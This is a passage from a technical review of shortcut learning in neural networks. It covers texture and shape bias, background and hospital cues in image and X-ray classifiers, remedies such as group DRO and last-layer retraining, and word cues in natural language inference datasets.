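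This is better evidence about global shape than the cue conflicts are, because neither version has any texture to compete with the shape. It also helps explain a result from Kim and colleagues, who found that networks' accuracy on the shapes in the old cue-conflict images correlated mainly with accuracy on line drawings of edges and hardly at all with accuracy on silhouettes. A high shape bias on the old test may therefore reflect how well a network uses local edges.

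Newer networks differ widely in their use of global shape. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used pairs of images that show different objects but are made from the same pieces, rearranged. A network that only tallies the pieces cannot get both images right. A BagNet performed at chance, while some other networks did well. Doshi and colleagues argue against treating shape and texture as rivals, since a good vision system could use both. Kim and colleagues found some support for this view in ResNet-50s, where networks more sensitive to both features tended to be more accurate on ImageNet.

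In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a much larger comparison in the journal *iScience*. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz, they tested people and more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were solid black silhouettes, and some showed a texture such as fur without an outline. Others filled the picture with many small objects, which preserved their inner details but destroyed the usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

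The deficit is unlikely to be specific to one design, given the number and variety of networks tested. However, solid silhouettes are unlike most training pictures, so the gap may reflect both poor use of global shape and unfamiliarity with such images, as in the earliest experiments by Geirhos and colleagues.

Different training can close at least one related gap between networks and people. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report that networks matched human accuracy in 3D perception experiments after training on sequences of images taken from several viewpoints, along with information about the camera's movement. Local detail is often enough to classify a single labelled photograph, whereas predicting how a scene looks from another viewpoint presumably depends more on its layout. Cutler and colleagues found that shading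 helped people most when they saw an object from an unusual angle, which suggests that they used it to work out the object's 3D form. But shading helped networks trained on single photographs most with ordinary views, as one would expect if they treated it as another surface pattern.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model combines a vision encoder, which processes images, with a language model, which answers questions about them. Many vision encoders are derived from CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions. In the suppression experiment, CLIP came closest to the human results. Kim and colleagues also found a consistent preference for shape in three versions of OpenCLIP and three of DINOv2, another large image model.

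*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that vision-language models have a stronger shape bias than their encoders, and that instructions can change this bias only within limits. These models remain weak on global shape and mostly miss large shapes formed by the arrangement of objects in a scene.

Their own experiments covered seven other conflicts in open-weight models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. In one, the researchers combined the coarse patches of light and dark from one picture with the fine detail from another. People chose the object in the coarse picture 79.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B. These figures don't measure texture bias, because fine detail includes sharp outlines as well as texture, but they do show that current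 models still weigh coarse and fine information differently from people and from one another.

Telling a model what to look for worked for some conflicts and failed for others. When two pictures stood side by side, an instruction to use the left or the right one succeeded almost every time. An instruction to use the coarse picture raised Gemma-4-12B's share for that picture only from 44.1% to 56.5%. Using probes, Gavrikov and colleagues found that several of the features for which instructions failed were hard to read from the encoder's output, which leaves the language model little to select from. Adding learned inputs to the encoder worked much better. It raised the share for the chosen feature to 87–99% in the conflicts between coarse and fine detail and between foreground and background.

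These models had up to 38 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first. The results may not apply to the largest commercial models or to models that can examine a picture step by step.

### Is the preferred feature simpler?

The evidence best supports the view that image-recognition networks rely more on local features, including texture, small contours and parts, than on the arrangement of the whole object. This evidence is strongest for older CNNs with standard training, and much weaker for CLIP and other recent models. It is still unclear whether networks rely more on texture than on local shape, because the cue-conflict images mix the two and the suppression experiment weakened them unequally.

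Local features are simpler in one measurable sense, because a rule based on them needs only a small window of the image. A BagNet with 9-pixel squares can apply such a rule without recording where anything is. A rule based on global shape must also relate distant parts of the picture. This measure suits CNNs, which build large windows out of small ones, better than transformers, which can compare distant squares from the first layer. Yet in the suppression experiment, the ViT transformer had much the same results as a ResNet-50 with modern training, so differences in window size between architectures alone do not explain what networks learn.

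None of these experiments calculated the five measures of simplicity discussed earlier for texture and shape. Frequency is especially easy to misapply, because the known bias towards low frequencies concerns how rapidly a network's output changes as its input changes, whereas texture consists of rapid changes across a picture. A rule that responds to fine fur could still have an output that changes slowly as the input changes.

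Trained on about the same number of pictures, ResNet-50 reached 92.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and 79.0% on the repainted version, where it could not use texture. On Marty and colleagues' account, this might mean that rules based on shape take longer to state than rules based on texture. However, repainting also damages some of the shapes, so the lower score may reflect missing information. Measuring the lengths of the two kinds of rule would require training networks on each feature separately, with many different amounts of data.

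Colour gives clearer evidence that simplicity alone does not determine which features networks use. In Scimeca and colleagues' artificial pictures, colour needed far fewer parameters than shape, and the networks relied on it. But the standard ResNet-50, trained on photographs, kept 92% of its accuracy in greyscale, and Burgert and colleagues report that accuracy nearly vanished when colour was the only feature left. Many different objects have the same colour, so it predicts ImageNet labels poorly.

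When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on other kinds of images, the features it relied on varied with the subject matter. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, which helps to diagnose diseases of the skin and other tissues. Those trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, which often distinguishes a field from a residential area. Texture is hardly a shortcut in such images, since it is part of what the labels mean.

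Predictive power therefore explains much of the difference between these networks. It may also explain some of the preference for local features on ImageNet, since BagNets can predict most of the labels from such features. Because these features are predictive as well as apparently easy to extract, this preference alone does not show that networks learn the simpler of two equally predictive rules.

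## Backgrounds and other incidental cues, and what it takes to make a network ignore them

Backgrounds and other incidental cues give clearer cases of shortcut learning than texture does. Fur is part of the cat, so it is debatable whether a network that recognises cats by their fur has made a mistake. But the ground under the cat, a marker on an X-ray and the trace left by a particular camera all lie outside the object, and few people would want a classifier to depend on them. Methods that try to make a network follow the intended rule have mostly been tested on cues of this kind.

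### Animals in unfamiliar places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives a real example of the cow-on-the-beach thought experiment, using a commercial image-tagging service. The service recognised a cow in a photograph of an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence. For one photograph of cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no cow.

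To measure the problem, researchers used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. Each camera records nearly the same background every time, and no photographer chooses the framing. The dataset had 57,868 pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. The researchers trained the network on pictures taken at ten of the places on even-numbered days. They then tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same places, and on pictures from nine places that were not in the training data.

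| Pictures | Error at familiar places | Error at new places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Each place had its own mix of species, so the background gave some indication of which animal was in the image. Cropping out most of the background cut errors by more than half. But the error at new places was still more than double that at familiar ones, so the background alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The cameras also differed in angle, lighting and type of flash, and cropping doesn't remove those differences.

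### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They sorted the pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. Because cutting and pasting leaves marks, they compared pasted pictures with a background from the object's own class to pasted pictures with a background from a random class.

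A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 82.3% on the first kind and 76.3% on the second. The drop ranged from 6 to 14 points across networks trained on all of ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 points across networks trained only on the nine classes. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, since they could search many backgrounds for each object.

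More accurate networks lost less accuracy when the background changed, although they also tended to extract more information from backgrounds. A network can therefore get better at using a cue while becoming less dependent on it.

Training on random backgrounds worked well. It raised accuracy on objects with random backgrounds by 17.3 points, and the resulting network scored only 15% on backgrounds alone, where guessing gives 11%. The network also did somewhat worse on the original pictures, as expected when the background is real evidence about the object. The method requires knowing which pixels belong to the object, which Xiao and colleagues determined using hand-drawn boxes around the objects and a program that traced the outlines.

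Newer networks still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the original object from 1,137 scenes and pasted in new objects that varied in how closely they were related to it. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the least related objects than for the most related. All 35 models showed this decline, including transformers and CLIP.

Bersch and colleagues counted two classes as "related" if their final-layer weights in ten trained classifiers pointed in similar directions. When they measured distance by the meanings of words instead, the curves looked quite different. The steady decline therefore reflects how classifiers group things, which need not match how people do. The pattern also varied by scene. Natural scenes mostly interfered with recognition, while in some scenes, more often ones of human surroundings, accuracy rose with distance.

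One transformer misidentified some objects even though many patches of the picture pointed to the right one. The network lost this evidence when it combined the patches into an answer. A simple procedure that used the patches to re-rank the possible answers improved accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop it.

### Which hospital took the X-ray?

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. The three sets contained 158,323 images in total. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so the hospital was a strong clue to the diagnosis.

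One can work out how strong. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images in the combined data and 20% of the others. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ignores the lungs, has an AUC of

½ × (1 + 0.91 − 0.20) ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images. Their network reached 0.931 on new images from the two systems together and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. The network's scores within each training hospital are more informative, at 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Much of its success on the combined set must have come from ranking one hospital's patients above the other's.

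A separate network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. To check that the difference in disease rates was responsible, the researchers drew new training sets with equal numbers of patients from each system and the same overall rate of pneumonia. When the two systems had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data. A roughly tenfold difference in rates improved its results at those hospitals but not in Indiana.

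Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained networks on even more flawed data, with positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any feature that distinguished the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, gathered mainly from scientific publications, and 112,120 images from the NIH. Networks trained on it lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain.

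X-rays carry a small letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the two sources. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. This changed the predictions in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

Testing on outside hospitals does not catch every such shortcut. The patient's position in front of the machine differed between positive and negative images in both the original dataset and the Spanish one, so a network could rely on position and still pass the test. Choosing data more carefully may help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.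 That comparison covers only the cues the researchers tested for, and DeGrave and colleagues found that networks transferred poorly even when both classes came from the same Spanish region.

### Cues that people cannot see

Some incidental cues are invisible to people, unlike the side marker on a radiograph. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. For example, pictures of football tend to be taken with longer lenses than pictures of plots of land, so the lens is a weak clue to the subject.

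They strengthened such a link by assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings and applying it to a chosen share of the class's training pictures. The rest got a random setting. As the share rose, a ResNet-50 became more sensitive to compression, and it did better on test pictures with the same link and worse on ordinary ones. It also became better at detecting resizing and the make of camera, although the researchers had not linked either to the classes.

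The natural links in ImageNet are much weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between compression and class is 0.047 in the usual version and 0.067 in a larger one. Weak artificial links caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, so invisible traces are unlikely to explain much of an ordinary network's success on ImageNet. They matter more in small medical datasets, where one machine may have examined most of the patients with a disease.

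Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) investigated this risk in photoacoustic imaging, a newer kind of scan that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound (*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*). They compared four scanners of the same model and found that each had its own pattern of noise, laser energy and faulty sensors. Even after the researchers corrected the visible flaws, a network could identify which scanner had examined a patient with an AUC of 1.0.

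They then trained networks to diagnose artery disease while varying the correlation between scanner and diagnosis. Networks trained with no correlation performed equally well whatever the correlation in the test data. Those trained with a correlation of −0.5 did well only if the test data had a similar correlation. When the training correlation was perfect, the networks' answers depended entirely on the scanner.

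A dataset's owners would prefer to find such cues before training anything. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present a tool called G-AUDIT, built at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It scores every recorded attribute of the data on two scales:

- Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label.
- Detectability is how well a network can infer the attribute from the image.

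Utility and detectability correspond roughly to predictive power and availability. In a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, the year and the image's original height and width ranked highest on the two measures combined, probably because they indicate the clinic or camera. Skin colour was fairly detectable but had a utility of zero, so it offered no shortcut to the diagnosis. Drenkow and colleagues estimate that relying on a cue as useful as the year could lower a network's AUC by about 0.2 in the worst case.

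The scores measure a risk, so a network trained on the data may not use the cue. But there is good evidence that the approach can find real shortcuts. To test its forerunner, *Data AUDIT* (2023), researchers planted nearly imperceptible marks in medical images and trained hundreds of models. The screening reliably picked out the marks that biased the models.

The larger limitation is that G-AUDIT can only score attributes that somebody recorded. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of the tool's developers, describes a cancer clinic whose photographs often include a ruler. If nobody recorded which photographs had rulers, the tool could flag the clinic but not the ruler.

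### Waterbirds

To compare remedies, researchers need a dataset in which they know the shortcut. The most widely used is Waterbirds, introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). It consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

| Training photographs | On land | On water |
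|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background alone predicts 95% of these labels, and the bird predicts all of them. Unlike with the hundred cows and camels, the intended rule therefore fits the data better than the background does, by 240 photographs out of 4,795. Each cell of the table is called a group, and the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it is lowest. A network that used only the background would score zero on this measure. Standard training gave 97.0% accuracy on average but 63.7% on the worst group.

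### Weighting the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, to which 56 photographs contribute very little. Sagawa and colleagues minimise the error of the worst group instead:

minimise over θ: max over *g* of *L*_g(θ)

where θ stands for the network's weights and *L*_g for its average loss on group *g*. The method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It runs as follows:

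1. A person records the background of every training photograph, which assigns each one to a group.
2. Each group starts with an equal weight.
3. At every step, the program draws an example, raises the weight of its group according to the loss, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. It then adjusts the network by gradient descent, in proportion to the group's weight.

Group DRO did not work well at first. A large network can memorise all 4,795 training photographs, which leaves almost no loss in any group and so no worst group to improve. With the usual settings, accuracy on the worst group was 76.9% with group DRO and 60.0% with standard training. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented memorisation and raised group DRO's accuracy to 84.6%. The same penalty reduced standard training's to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every photograph minimises its average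 error by fitting the larger groups at the expense of the smallest.

Networks also overfit small groups more, so the researchers added *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *n*_g is the group's size and *C* is a constant. The extra term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4%. Sampling each group equally often reached 88.0%.

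Someone must know in advance that the background is the problem and record it for every training photograph. The data must also contain exceptions. With the hundred cows and camels, two of the four groups would be empty, so there would be no photographs in them to weight more heavily.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, need far fewer group labels. They rely on the finding that a network can represent the intended feature in its inner layers while giving it too little influence on the answer. Their method has three steps:

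1. Train the network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Assemble a small balanced set from photographs held back from training, keeping all of the smallest group and equally many from each of the others.
3. Discard the network's last layer, which turns the inner features into an answer, and fit a new one to the balanced set.

In the balanced set, the background no longer predicts the label, so the new layer gives it little weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. (The starting point is higher than in the work by Sagawa and colleagues because standard training is sensitive to its settings.)

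Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether networks had already learned the birds' features by showing them the birds on plain grey backgrounds. A network trained on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird scored only 38.4% on the worst group of the normal test, but 94% on the grey pictures. This is less surprising given that the network had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, and may have learned the features there.

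The method also worked on several datasets without such earlier training. It was limited when digits and photographs of vehicles predicted the label equally well, as in the experiments by Shah and colleagues, because the inner layers did not represent the vehicles well enough. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that a network can discard a useful feature before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to features from every layer and improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

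A person still has to label the backgrounds of the held-back photographs. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that the second stage requires a balanced set free of the shortcut.

### Learning several rules before choosing one

Another approach is to learn several rules that fit the data and decide between them afterwards. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train a set of models together and penalise them for responding to the same features:

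1. For each model, the program calculates how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. This list is the model's input gradient.
2. It adds a penalty to the loss when the input gradients of two models line up.
3. Training lowers the error and the penalty together, which pushes the models towards different features.
4. Someone chooses a model from the set.

The two-weight model described earlier shows the effect. Its input gradient is its pair of weights, so for two copies with weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) and (*v*₁, *v*₂), the overlap is *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂. Ordinary training gives both copies the same 2 to 1 mixture. The overlap falls to zero if one copy uses only the strong feature and the other uses only the weak one, and both copies still fit every example.

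On Waterbirds, one model might come to rely on the water and another on the bird. Training the models doesn't require knowing which feature is which, but choosing between them does, and that usually takes some photographs in which the bird and background don't match, such as a waterbird on land. It may also be that none of the models follows the intended rule, since they can differ in many ways.

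*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains one network with several final layers, called heads. Every head must fit the labelled training data, but the heads' answers on a second, unlabelled set of pictures should be statistically independent. Training penalizes the mutual information between two heads, which is the number of bits that one head's answer reveals about the other's.

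Suppose the unlabelled collection holds equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Four rules fit the original hundred photographs, and the penalty for a pair of heads depends on which ones they follow:

| First head | Second head | Shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Green below | Green below | 1 bit |
| Cow-shaped | Cow only if both | 0.31 bits |
| Cow only if both | Cow if either | 0.12 bits |
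| Cow-shaped | Green below | 0 bits |

Only the last pair shares nothing, so the penalty favours the two rules that a person would want to compare. A person can then choose between the heads by labelling a few of the pictures on which they disagree, or by looking at a map of the regions each head uses. In this example, one labelled picture of a cow on sand is enough.

That is very little labelling, but the unlabelled pictures matter as much as the label. If they too came only from green pastures and deserts, the two heads could give identical answers whether both followed "green below" or one followed "cow-shaped". Someone has to collect pictures from places where cow-shaped animals stand on ground that isn't green, or where other animals stand on green ground.

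### Can a remedy do without such information?

As the surveyor's case showed, someone could use the same hundred photographs to teach different rules. When the training data fit two such rules perfectly, no method can reliably find the intended one without further information.

That information doesn't have to be labels. Stojnić and colleagues made a ResNet-50 much less sensitive to cameras and compression by randomly changing the colours of training pictures, blurring them and turning some grey, without recording which camera took each picture. But choosing these changes means assuming that colour and fine detail don't determine the label, which would be a poor assumption for diagnosing skin disease. The researchers' other method trains an extra layer to hide the compression setting from a classifier trained to detect it. This method needs a compression label for every picture, which they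 produced automatically by recompressing ImageNet.

Some methods train a network to ignore which source an image came from, but they may not help with the COVID-19 data, even if the source of every image is known. DeGrave and colleagues point out that these methods cannot work when all the images from one source are positive and all the images from the other are negative, because a network that can't distinguish the sources can't distinguish the diagnoses either.

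Waterbirds is a harder test of the claim, because the bird already predicts the label more reliably than the background does. Several methods exploit this without group labels for the training photographs. Just Train Twice, proposed in 2021, trains one network normally, assumes that most of the photographs this network gets wrong are exceptions to the shortcut, and gives them extra weight when training a second network. The table compares it with other methods, using results that Kirichenko and colleagues collected.

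| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Where it uses group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | Nowhere |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | Held-back photographs, to choose settings |
| Standard training on equal-sized groups | 89.1% | Training and held-back photographs |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | Training and held-back photographs |
| Retraining the last layer | 92.9% | Held-back photographs, to fit the layer and choose settings |

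Just Train Twice comes closer to group DRO than to standard training, but it still uses group labels to choose its settings. Kirichenko and colleagues say that virtually all methods in this field do the same, including those that train without group labels. Choosing settings by average accuracy alone can hide a failure on one group. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training early, for example, average accuracy was 93.8% but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

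In principle, a method could still work on Waterbirds without any group labels, since a learner that always found the most accurate rule would use the bird. This depends on the intended rule being the most accurate one. But on the pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, the most accurate rule would use the hospital, much as it would use the ink around skin lesions. More images from the same two hospitals would only reinforce that rule.

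## Word cues in place of meaning in language models

People who write examples for a language dataset fall into habits that can reveal the labels, much as a hospital's equipment can reveal the diagnosis in an X-ray. Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise sentence and a hypothesis sentence and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge" but not "The judge paid the actor", even though the last sentence uses only words from the premise. Other pairs are either contradictions or neutral, where neutral means that the hypothesis might be true.

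### Labels without the premise

To build SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for natural language inference, researchers showed paid workers a premise and asked for three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label. The correct label depends on the premise, which the classifier never saw, so the extra accuracy must come from habits in how the workers wrote their hypotheses.

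To write a contradiction, workers often used "no" or "never", or described someone as sleeping, which rules out most activities. For a neutral sentence, they added a reason or purpose. For an entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". Some of these habits may have come from the SNLI instructions, whose example included "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". Even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so the classifier must have combined many cues.

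Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into easy ones, which the classifier had labeled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three models that were also given the premises scored 87.6% on the easy MultiNLI pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the models used the cues, but it probably overstates how much, because the easy pairs also include sound inferences such as the one from "dog" to "animal". Deleting the easy pairs wouldn't rid the data of cues either, because if every contradiction containing "no" disappeared, "no" would become a cue for the other two labels.

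### Shared words

Other cues depend on how the two sentences relate. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied these cues in the language model BERT. BERT is first pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled text, mainly by filling in hidden words, and then fine-tuned on a labelled dataset. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, it scored 84% on the ordinary test.

McCoy and colleagues then gave it HANS, a shifted test of 30,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Half of the pairs are entailments. HANS targets three shortcuts, all of which answer "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats part of the premise in some way:

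| The hypothesis repeats | Example where the shortcut fails | MultiNLI pairs for / against the shortcut | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the premise, in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 | 16% |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 | 4% |
| A complete grammatical unit | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 | 16% |

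BERT got 95 to 99% of the true entailments right because it answered "entailment" almost every time. When the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first, it got none right. The difficulty of the sentences does not explain this pattern, since people recruited online averaged 76%, with almost the same accuracy on pairs with and without entailment, and three linguists averaged 97%.

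The first shortcut gives the right answer for 89% of the MultiNLI pairs to which it applies. The 261 exceptions, where the intended rule does better, make up less than 0.1% of the training set. About half of them have a negation only in the premise, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care", so a network could handle them with a second word cue. Waterbirds also contains exceptions to its shortcut, but they make up 5% of its training photographs.

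When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training set, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%, with no loss on MultiNLI. This supports the view that the original training data caused BERT's errors on HANS. But BERT could also learn new shortcuts from the added pairs. When all the passive sentences in those pairs were examples of non-entailment, BERT got every passive entailment wrong.

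Methods designed to remove the shortcut have done less well. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scored 10%, 1% and 5% on the three kinds of non-entailment in HANS. The method with the best overall score raised these figures to 55%, 19% and 35%.

### A balanced test of arguments

BERT also seemed to do well on a test of reasoning about arguments, until Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, balanced the word cues. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two warrants, assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

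BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. But when BERT was given only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%. One cue was the word "not", which appeared in just one of the warrants in 64% of items. Choosing that warrant gave the right answer in 61% of those cases, but in only 52% of them on the test items, so BERT must have used other cues as well.

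Niven and Kao paired each item with a copy that made the opposite claim, so that the other warrant became correct. For example, to conclude that Google *is* a harmful monopoly even though people can choose not to use it, one must assume that all other search engines redirect to it. Any rule that ignores the claim gets exactly one item in each pair right. BERT's average accuracy fell to 50%, and its best run to 53%.

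"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" concludes that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". That seems a fair description of the models tested, but they were fine-tuned on only 1,210 items, so the result is weak evidence about what BERT could have learned from more or better data.

### When grammar beats a surface cue

BERT might fail on HANS because it cannot represent the relevant grammar, or because it can but relies on shared words anyway. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, designed experiments that separate these explanations. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, whose pretraining text they estimate at 30 billion words.

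They fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks in which a grammatical rule and a surface rule both predicted every label. Simplified sentences show the design of one task:

| Sentence | Main verb ends in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats who eat the mice are purring | Yes | Yes | Training, label 1 |
| Cats who are eating mice purr | No | No | Training, label 0 |
| Cats who eat mice are purring | Yes | No | Test |
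| Cats who are eating the mice purr | No | Yes | Test |

This setup is the same as in the cow and camel example. The researchers scored each model on the test sentences, from 1 if it always followed the grammatical rule to −1 if it always followed the surface rule.

The researchers first checked that the models could learn each feature when no other feature competed with it. Most could, even with little pretraining, although two of the four grammatical features were hard for models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words. On the ambiguous tasks, only the public RoBERTa used the grammatical rule with any regularity, and it still often used the surface rule. Models therefore needed far more pretraining to prefer the grammatical features than to represent them.

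The researchers then replaced a small share of the training sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule:

| Words of pretraining | Share of disambiguating sentences at which the grammatical rule took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Partly, even at 0% |

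In one task, the surface feature was whether the sentence was in title case. The public RoBERTa needed only ten disambiguating sentences in 10,000 to learn the grammatical rule, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed a hundred.

The choice also depended on the surface feature. The public RoBERTa usually ignored the word "the", even when that word predicted every label, but the models strongly favoured title case over grammar. Most models, including those with less pretraining, ignored sentence length. Evidently, networks don't always use features that people find easy to describe.

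The public RoBERTa's pretraining text included news and web pages, while the smaller models used only Wikipedia and books, so the amount of text may not be the only reason it did best. But among the smaller models too, more pretraining made the grammatical rule easier to teach.

### Which feature is easier to extract?

Lightly pretrained models could learn grammatical features but did not prefer them. BERT has a similar gap. Researchers can recover who did what to whom from its internal representations with over 90% accuracy, yet it fails when the subject and object are swapped. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) suggest that which feature a model uses depends on how easily it can extract each one after pretraining and how many counterexamples to the shortcut it sees in fine-tuning.

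They measured ease of extraction by description length, using the same prequential coding that Marty and colleagues later applied to coloured digits. For each pair of features they calculated

relative ease = *L*(shortcut) / *L*(intended feature)

where *L* is the description length. A value above 1 means that the intended feature is easier to extract than the shortcut.

The researchers made 20 datasets in which models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one, the intended feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the sentence began with a word such as "often". They increased the share of counterexamples to the shortcut from zero to 50% and recorded the share at which each model followed the intended rule almost perfectly.

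Models needed fewer counterexamples when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained model. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, T5 learned it without any counterexamples, even though both features predicted every label.

Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that ease of extraction causes the choice of feature. The measure also risks being circular, as in Marty and colleagues' work.

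### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

Large language models can also learn a task from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 sets of 16 examples that fitted two rules. In one set, the positive reviews were all about films and the negative ones all about restaurants, so the labels could stand for sentiment or topic. On reviews where the two rules gave different labels, GPT-3 strongly tended to label by sentiment. It also generally used sentiment rather than punctuation, length or the presence of words such as "food".

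On inference tasks, the result depended on the version of GPT-3. The base version was only pretrained, while the tuned version was also trained to follow instructions. The table shows how often each version followed a rival feature instead of entailment when the two disagreed. For the last column, half of the examples in the prompt fitted only the rival feature.

| Rival feature | Base, ambiguous prompt | Tuned, ambiguous prompt | Tuned, prompt favouring the rival |
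|---|---|---|---|
| Genre (government or fiction) | 87.9% | 28.7% | 66.0% |
| Shared words | 69.5% | 39.2% | 51.9% |
| Length of hypothesis | 52.3% | 27.3% | 40.1% |
| Negation in hypothesis | 41.9% | 34.7% | 35.4% |

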